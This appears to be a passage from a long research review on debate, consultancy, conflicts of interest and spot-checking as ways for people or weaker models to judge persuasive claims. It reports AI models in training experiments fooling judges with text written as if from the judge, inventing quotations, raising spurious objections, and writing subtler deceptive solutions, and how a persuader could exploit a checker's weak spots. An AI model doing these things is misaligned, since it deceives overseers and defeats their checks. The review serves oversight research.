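Judges outside the laboratory often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgments in both groups, though mainstream judges benefited more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the discussion, confidence rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate.

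In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported an experiment on topics that most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded research into them and decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no text to quote from, and nothing guaranteed that the facts they cited were true.

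The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five versions of the experiment. Judges picked a statement before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant, and in two versions they then discussed the question with others.

| What judges did | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
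| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That rise probably overstates how much debate helps, because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. People who guess wrong the first time will sometimes guess right the second, so such a group tends to improve even if it learns nothing. The average of the four groups that read debates, which rose from about 49% to 58%, is a better guide.

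Judges who read a debate ended with 57.6% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for those who questioned a consultant. But the percentages imply only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners once flew might correctly answer a question about a later crash. Judges got 58.4% of the related questions right (plausible range 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers point out that this result did not differ significantly from the one for the debated questions. But with so few judges, the study could have missed a real difference of more than ten points, so whether the benefit carries over remains open.

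The answer key is another weak point, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialists checked them. For example, they counted as true the general belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A specialist might dispute that, depending on what counts as an organ.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped their human judges into panels, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. The panels' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debates to 65.3%. The panels reused judgments from the other versions of the experiment, so their results aren't separate evidence that debate works.

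Weighting judgments by confidence helped because more confident judgments were more often right. After a debate, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A persuader who learned to make people confident in false answers would remove this advantage, and these debaters had not been trained to do so.

Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human panels, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. It sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time.

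Panels made up of different models did better. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, which may also have helped. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any of the AI panels.

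### Why AI judges gain less

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers want AI models to judge most debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, this did not work reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but most of the other commercial models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that was not due to chance.

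The commercial models already knew most of the answers (e in the formula was already high), so debaters could teach them little but had many chances to mislead them. Gemma's collapse suggests that a judge can also be too weak to tell which arguments are good.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming task or visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong solution in three of the five pairs of models they tested, and made no difference in the other two.

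In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence led the judge to do less of its own reasoning. Without a critic, these judges had worked through the problem themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts. With a critic, they had done so in only 16% to 31% of them, and otherwise mostly summarized what each side had said. The two conditions always appeared together, so these five pairs can't show whether either would be enough alone.

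A single objection from the critic gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate, which agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' results. Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Someone checking a chatbot's answer could therefore get much of the benefit by asking a different system for its strongest objection and then checking that objection.

### When style moves the verdict

The experiments so far mostly varied who argued and what the judge knew. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, kept the evidence nearly constant and varied how one side presented it. AI models argued over four detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither side could invent facts. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical style meant to exploit a known bias, such as people's tendency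 to be impressed by length or technical language.

Each of 369 people who had not read the story read one debate and named the culprit, earning a bonus if they were right. The styles moved verdicts toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong, by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment shows that the styles worked as a group but cannot identify which ones did.

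Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates. Six AI models judged every draft, and the researchers kept a styled version only if it moved at least one model toward the side using the style and none away from it. They rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of testing drafts on an artificial audience and using the ones that work, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, rather than the effect of adopting a style alone. An optimized persuader would probably test drafts this way too, and could test far more of them.

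Only one side in each debate used a style, so the experiment can't show what happens when both do. If the effects cancel out, the right side would win about as often as before, but the debates would be harder to read. Training would still reward each debater for adopting the style, because a debater that didn't would lose about one debate in twelve that it could have won.

Style aside, judges still did poorly, naming the culprit roughly half the time. They named him 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also mean that two of the stories were easier. The researchers had made all four stories hard by having the other persuader accuse the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most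 often blamed.

Judges who correctly identified the side using a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them. Alternatively, judges who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative, since they answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A future experiment could test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence makes them more accurate.

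### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when debaters learn from thousands of verdicts on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution to a problem, Bob argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

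When Alice was trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. When Bob argued against her, she did not do this, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level.

Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, which is only two percentage points. The lack of a decline is more valuable, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

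This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favor, and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

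Bob's arguments did not become honest even when Alice's solutions improved. Under the usual instructions he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he almost stopped doing so as training went on, because he earned more by objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading problems. Letting Alice reply restored much of her lost accuracy, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

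A developer might accept this, since the product is a model that solves problems correctly and nobody has to believe Bob. But it's a serious problem for someone who reads the debate to find out what is true. The problems were also easier to judge than most disputes, because each had a definite answer that the judge could try to work out. No human judged any of the debates.

### Cooperation instead of opposition

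If competition teaches debaters to bluff, asking them to cooperate might work better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 difficult exam questions on which two capable AI models disagreed and one was right. In their method, the two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then gives the final verdict. The results below are averaged over three sets of questions, two weak judges and two pairs of models.

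| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than chance here, since picking at random between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Cooperation did better than chance, but the judge contributed little to that. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. That judge was therefore about as accurate as the models' consensus, and it almost always accepted their answer even when it was wrong.

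In each pair, one model was right more often than the other. A judge who always sided with that model would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with cooperation. This strategy follows Goldman's advice to rely on track records. A judge can use it without understanding the arguments, but must know which model has the better record on similar questions. The judge in this experiment had no way to learn that.

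Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and say both methods are vulnerable if a model doesn't. That assumption is in question when the models are optimized to persuade. Persuaders with a shared interest, such as two sellers of glyphosate, could cooperate and still agree on something false. Cooperation is more promising where disagreement comes from honest mistakes, as it may when two doctors read the same scan differently.

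### How the results fit together

The positive and negative results can both be true because they involve different mixtures of the formula's two effects. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges could learn decisive facts from a text they couldn't read, so e rose a great deal. Carro and colleagues' judges also lacked facts, but they had no guarantee that the ones they heard were true, and they gained less. Liu and colleagues held the evidence nearly constant, so style could affect little besides g. The 8.6-point shift doesn't contradict the earlier gains, because a judge could learn from a debate and still be swayed by how one side argued.

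Optimizing debaters to win could change both quantities. Judges found the truth more often when Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, but training made Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted critic better at exploiting its judge. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard a developer has optimized the debaters against a particular judge and whether that judge can check what they say. Human judges might resist longer than AI judges because they differ more from each other, or give in sooner because they tire and can't reread everything. No experiment has yet measured this with strongly trained debaters.

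A better test would combine features that were split across the 2026 experiments. Carro and Liu and their colleagues used human judges but did not train their debaters to win, while Kenton and colleagues trained theirs against a single AI judge. The new test could train debaters on the verdicts of many people and then try them on new judges. It would need questions whose answers are unknown to everyone in the experiment but can be established later. A good example is whether another team will be able to reproduce a published laboratory result, since debaters can find real weaknesses in the original paper and neither they nor the judges can have memorized the outcome.

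Researchers should compare judges who answer alone, judges who hear one persuader that chose its own side, judges who read two separate cases, and judges who read a debate. To reliably detect a nine-point difference between two of these groups, they would need about 480 judges in each, roughly five times as many as read the first debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment. They should also repeat the test at several stages of the debaters' training. If debate favors truth, judges should become more accurate as the debaters improve. If accuracy rises at first and then falls while judges become more confident, the debaters have learned to exploit them.

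## Whether a source's interest predicts errors that checking misses

Most debate experiments assign each persuader a side, so they can't show whether people with a real stake in an answer are wrong more often than people without one. Researchers have compared work by drug companies and paid expert witnesses, who do have a stake, with work by others on the same questions.

If checking an argument screens off its origin in practice, then among arguments that pass the same check, those from interested parties should be wrong no more often than the rest:

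P(wrong | passes, interested source) = P(wrong | passes, disinterested source)

This is hard to test because researchers seldom know for certain which arguments are wrong, and interested parties may choose to defend different claims than disinterested ones do. Suppose half the claims academics test are true and, as in the earlier examples, 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones pass the check. About 86% of the claims that pass are then true. A company that tests only promising drugs might start with 70% true claims. If its true claims also passed 60% of the time but its false ones passed 20% of the time, about 88% of its passing claims would be true. The company would look slightly more reliable than the academics, although the check missed twice as large a share of its false claims.

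### Drug trials that pass the same checks

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) draws on 75 papers, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

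| Feature of the study | How often sponsored studies had it, relative to others | Plausible range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
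| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent studies favored a treatment, the first ratio would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for that ratio and low for conclusions.

Medical reviewers usually check a trial with a "risk of bias" tool. They use it to judge, for example, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed who received which treatment (blinding), and reported all the outcomes they had planned to. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these criteria, and better on blinding, so the Cochrane review concludes that standard quality ratings can't explain the gap. Lisa Bero, one of its authors, said in Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

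But a favorable result may be correct. The reviewers had no independent measure of how well each treatment works, so their figures don't prove that sponsored studies are wrong more often. A careful reader could also catch part of the problem by comparing a study's conclusions with its results, which were less likely to agree in sponsored studies.

A much smaller comparison, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or disclosed no funding. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Most reviews in both groups also failed the quality check because they had a high risk of bias (three of the four sponsored reviews and 20 of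 the 23 others), so the comparison provides little evidence about arguments that pass such a check.

### The same drugs with different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, either of which could explain their better results. To remove these influences, she compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

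A drug's advantage over the other treatments in a trial averaged 0.35 standard deviations. It was 0.17 (49%) higher when the drug's own maker was involved. Every trial was randomized and double-blind, and the gap was still 0.16 after Oostrom accounted for dose, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled.

Most of the gap seems to come from which trials reached publication. Trials with a sponsor were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was weaker for drugs without a sponsor. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials she had found, the gap shrank by 20%. But her data had results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She estimated that including the missing trials would shrink the gap by 50% to 90%, depending on her assumptions, but warns that these estimates are rough.

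A reader could therefore check every published trial, find sound methods and accurate figures, and still overestimate the drug. This is a real case of the problem in Yudkowsky's coin example. It can happen without anyone falsifying data. Some company scientists may sincerely believe that a disappointing trial isn't worth writing up, while others may withhold it to protect sales. Oostrom's figures can't distinguish between these motives, but the omission misleads the reader equally in either case.

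Sponsors can also influence a result through a trial's design. Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial in which the herb St. John's wort did not work for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed, and even the herb's strongest supporters didn't claim it helped such people. Oostrom found little sign that choices like this explained the overall gap, but she could measure only some features of each trial.

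### Studies that found no gap

Other research has found no clear effect of funding. Wang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, reviewed 80 studies of how the features of trials relate to their results. Only a few looked at industry funding, and none of those found a statistically significant link with the size of a treatment's effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* also reports almost no difference between cardiovascular trials with and without industry funding (a ratio of 1.01). But 88% of those trials had industry funding, so there were few others to compare them with.

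These findings may be compatible with Oostrom's. A trial of Effexor against Prozac counts as industry-funded whether Wyeth or Eli Lilly pays for it, so a study that records only whether a trial had industry funding could average two opposite biases and find no bias. Oostrom recorded which company made each drug, and her gap was largest, at 83%, when she compared industry-funded trials with each other. But her evidence comes mainly from antidepressants, whose effects researchers measure on subjective scales, and the same discount may be too large for a drug whose effect a blood test can measure.

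Wang and colleagues also found that trials reported larger effects when the people assessing patients knew who had received the treatment, but only if the trials had industry funding. This comes from a subgroup analysis, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, a reader should worry more about this flaw in a sponsored trial than in an independent one.

### Experts who scored the same files

Drug companies choose what to test and what to publish. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues removed both choices in an experiment on expert witnesses, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training if they would later score offenders' files for $100 each. A retired lawyer told half of the 108 participating experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense, speaking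 to each group for 15 minutes. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four experts guessed that the case was fake.

All the experts scored the same three main files, but on a widely used measure of psychopathy, the prosecution's experts averaged about three points higher than the defense's. At least one group's average must therefore have been off by 1.5 points or more. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The differences were smaller on a second measure of risk, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

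The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. Some experts show this bias, but not all.

Honest error is the more likely explanation. The fee was the same whatever score an expert gave, and when the researchers later sent participants the results, participants tended to think other kinds of experts were the biased ones. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. Some may still have slanted their scores in the hope of getting more work. The lawyer who talked to them may also have persuaded them of his side's case before they gave their scores.

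In real trials, lawyers also choose experts who already agree with them. According to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, field studies can't explain why experts lean toward the side that hired them. McAuliff and Arter, in *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, asked 100 experts about a simulated child abuse case. The experts were more willing to testify for the prosecution when the police interview with the child was not very suggestive, and for the defense when it was highly suggestive. Even if each expert were sincere, the jury would still hear an opinion that a lawyer had selected.

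Later experiments suggest that the effect of being hired varies. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave a case summary to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants rated the alleged victim's statement about equally credible whichever side had supposedly hired them. But those working for the defense put more weight on the evidence against the statement than those working for the alleged victim's side. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with every possible explanation, but this made no measurable difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe a recent experiment by other researchers in which letters from opposing sides produced no bias.

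### How much people discount

Telling people about a source's interest helps only if they then discount its claims by about the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. In one of its experiments, described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for people who were paid more for guessing it accurately.

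Disclosure also made the advice worse. Advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and they had a reason to, because they expected listeners to discount what they said. A listener who does discount the advice can still end up worse off than if there had been no warning. Suppose a jar holds $20 and an adviser who gains from high guesses says $24. A listener who trusts the adviser is off by $4. If disclosure leads the adviser to say $30 and the listener subtracts $4, the listener guesses $26 and is off by $6.

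The same researchers found a partial remedy in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), where people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results, and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Murrie's experts did not think of themselves as biased, so they could not have given such a warning.

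Disclosure laws can change how persuaders behave even if readers ignore the disclosures, but not always as intended. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes research on American states that publicly posted drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants. This may have prevented some unnecessary prescriptions, but it may also have left some patients without a useful drug.

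People are also not skeptical enough when a source withholds information. Many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's game underestimated how bad the withheld information was until repeated feedback corrected them. Doctors reading published trials rarely get such feedback, because they don't see the unpublished trials that would correct them.

### What an AI label tells the reader

Several proposed laws would require labels on AI-generated text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read one of four messages that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or named no author.

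The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Support was almost the same with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, plausible range −1.73 to 1.96), so the AI label might have reduced the messages' effect by up to 18%, but probably not by more. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The labels had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the messages were.

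The participants read the same text under every label, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors, so readers who gave it equal weight may have been right. The result therefore doesn't show that they discounted too little. The label also identified only who wrote the message. Readers couldn't learn from it that GPT-4o had instructions to persuade, or whether anyone had picked the message because it persuaded best. A better test would compare "AI-generated" with a label such as "the most persuasive of twenty versions", which gives readers a reason to discount the message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

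Other experiments have found labels matter more. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI instead of a human, particularly a human expert. In another, people disliked effective vaccine messages when they thought an AI had written them. The effect was minimal in a third, which tailored messages to each reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label reduced persuasion mainly among older participants, who moved about three points less than with the human label.

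### Discounting too much

Readers can make the opposite error with those vaccine messages by rejecting accurate, useful ones because an AI wrote them. The same can happen with drug trials. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials, so a doctor who ignored all industry-funded trials would discard most of the evidence about which drugs work, including the trials with better blinding. Oostrom mentions evidence that doctors already discount trials with drug company funding, but this doesn't show whether they discount them too much or too little.

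The average gap that Oostrom found, 0.17 standard deviations, gives a rough idea of how much to reduce a company's reported result. If a company's own trial reports an advantage of 0.52 for its drug, the gap suggests an advantage of 0.35, about a third less. Dismissing the trial amounts to guessing that the advantage is zero. If 0.35 is right, that guess is off by twice as much as the company's figure.

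Discounting only one side can also be worse than discounting neither. Pacific Standard mentions research suggesting that jurors in cases about sexual predators doubt the defense's experts more than the state's. Suppose a neutral expert would give an offender 29 on the psychopathy measure, just below the common danger threshold of 30. The prosecution's expert gives 30.5 and the defense's gives 27.5. A juror who trusts both equally and averages their scores gets 29. A juror who ignores the defense's expert as biased gets 30.5 and wrongly puts the offender above the threshold.

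### When to set a discount before reading

When the likely errors wouldn't show in the text and someone has measured how far similar sources lean, a reader should decide how much to discount a source before reading it. Published drug trials meet both conditions. A reader who waits until after reading a convincing report may decide that it needs no discount. For a chatbot told to persuade, a reader could start from the share of accurate claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though that share varied widely between models.

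If nobody has measured a source's bias, the reader has to guess its size, and that guess is uncertain. It is better to compare the source's work with work on the same question by someone with no stake in the answer. This kind of comparison helped people who saw biased and unbiased advice together. A court that doubts an expert's score could give the file to a second expert without revealing which side had asked for the score.

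Close checking should replace the discount when it covers everything the source's interest could have influenced. Suppose a reader obtains every registered trial of a drug, including the unpublished ones, and averages the results. Oostrom estimates that missing trials account for 50% to 90% of the 0.17 gap, so the reader should keep a discount of only 0.02 to 0.09. Subtracting the full 0.17 would correct for the missing trials twice. But rereading the published trials more carefully would not justify a smaller discount, because it can't reveal what the company left out.

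Borgert and colleagues' point that nobody has identified a scientific flaw in the glyphosate review is weak, because a review that relied on unpublished company studies could mislead readers without containing a flaw they could find. Their argument that regulators with more data agreed with the review could count for more. If those regulators examined the underlying studies, and not just the company's summaries, their work is a good reason to discount the review less.

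## Requiring arguments that can be checked in parts

Readers of the glyphosate review could check only what its writers chose to include. A judge who can question the persuader can also withhold acceptance until the persuader breaks the argument into pieces small enough to test. This demands less of the persuader than a machine-checked proof does, and the judge doesn't have to rely on an overall impression.

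Zhang and colleagues work out when such questioning of an AI system justifies accepting its claim, using a model that allows for human mistakes. In their main example, the system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs until 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, she rejects the claim. She may also ask for explanations, but these don't count toward acceptance.

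### What a passed check is worth

The guarantee depends on two numbers. One, q, is the most often that a false claim can pass a check that the person does correctly. The other, c, is the least often that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every check done wrongly lets the claim through, so a false claim passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

Multiplying these figures across rounds gives an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes every round. The person accepts the claim once that limit falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, and rejects it if any check fails.

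Zhang and colleagues apply this to an AI system that has multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The person picks a random set of columns in the system's answer, adds them up, and compares the total with what the original tables give for the same columns. If a column is wrong, the totals can't match both with and without it, so each check exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If the person does about 99% of checks correctly, a wrong answer passes one check at most 50.5% of the time and five checks at most 3.3% of the time. A right answer passes all five at least 91% of the time, allowing for occasional unusable replies from the system.

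Redoing the whole multiplication perfectly would catch any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that people would multiply correctly only 94% of the time, which would let through up to 6.2% of wrong answers. Under these assumptions, the five small checks are safer. When the researchers halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, redoing it also meets the 5% limit.

The schedule is much harder to check by sampling. If it has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random draw lands on the conflict one time in 100. An organizer who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. With 200 checks, she could instead go through the whole list twice and, if her mistakes were independent, catch the conflict 99% of the time. Sampling saves work only when an error anywhere would show up in many possible checks, as a wrong number does in the random sums.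 A long argument that one bad step can ruin is more like the schedule.

Following up suspicions also increases the number of checks needed. If the organizer draws her question at random in only one round out of five and otherwise asks whatever the conversation suggests, she needs 1,663 passed checks. The system's answers may have steered her other questions, so the calculation doesn't count those as evidence.

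### When the same mistake repeats

The calculation does not require mistakes to be independent. But c must hold in every round, whatever the system has said so far, so a person's average success rate is not enough.

Suppose a check done correctly exposes a false claim half the time, and people do 90% of checks correctly. If everyone makes mistakes at random, a false claim gets past a person who does ten checks at most 0.25% of the time. But the average would also be 90% if one person in ten always did the check wrongly and everyone else always did it correctly. A false claim could then get past all of the people who do it wrongly, so it would pass about 10% of the time overall, about 40 times as often. Having each person do more checks would not help, because the same people would repeat their mistake.

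A persuader who knows the judge's weak points can get even more false claims accepted. Suppose people do 98% of checks correctly in trials and make mistakes only when the figures are in one confusing layout. The formula appears to limit false acceptances to 3.5% after five checks, but a system that has learned which layout confuses people can use it every time, and all its false claims may pass. Its answers don't have to be false, since Zhang and colleagues note that accurate answers can also be presented in a way that makes them harder to check. The organizer can protect herself by not letting the system control the materials she checks. She already writes her own list and uses the original records, and she could also put the entries into her own format.

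The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If a persuader could revise a false claim after each rejection and try again, ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of being accepted, would give it a 40% chance of success.

Nobody has tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own questions and did not follow the acceptance rule, so the results describe ordinary cross-examination. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers that a stronger model gave and never changed. It accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was not evidence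 that an answer was right.

Some evidence about human judges is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to produce arguments that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model got more of them right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

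The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier. They rewarded the prover for solutions that convinced the verifier and were correct in its helpful role or wrong in its "sneaky" role. Before each round, they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its training data included solutions from earlier rounds, so it could learn from the tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers.

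Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. The final solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But they were correct less often than those from the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The training that made honest solutions easier for people to judge also made the sneaky ones subtler. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might only turn a phrase into the wrong equation. Contractors became worse at catching them, although this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. A developer who kept only the sneaky role would have a model that was good at deceiving people who have little time to check its work.

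The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are easier to find in grade-school math than in toxicology.

Researchers have since tried to replace the trained verifier with one whose weaknesses are known. According to Zhang and colleagues, Amit and others (2025), in *A theory for worst-case vs. average-case guarantees for LLMs*, train a "Self-Proving Model" to convince a fixed verifier specified by hand. The limit on false acceptances must then hold against any persuader, while the model's success at defending true answers is only an average. In 2026 Chen, Kalai and Xi designed a method that can catch a single AI system's wrong claim using only a few human judgments,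 but it treats those judgments as correct by definition.

### When checking costs more than producing

Volunteers who run a website can't question every author for several rounds. AI has reduced the work of writing an argument much more than the work of checking one, so some sites now filter submissions partly by where they come from.

Researchers use arXiv to post papers before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. It described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. The requirement also applies to papers written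 by people, and it relies on journal and conference reviewers to do the checking.

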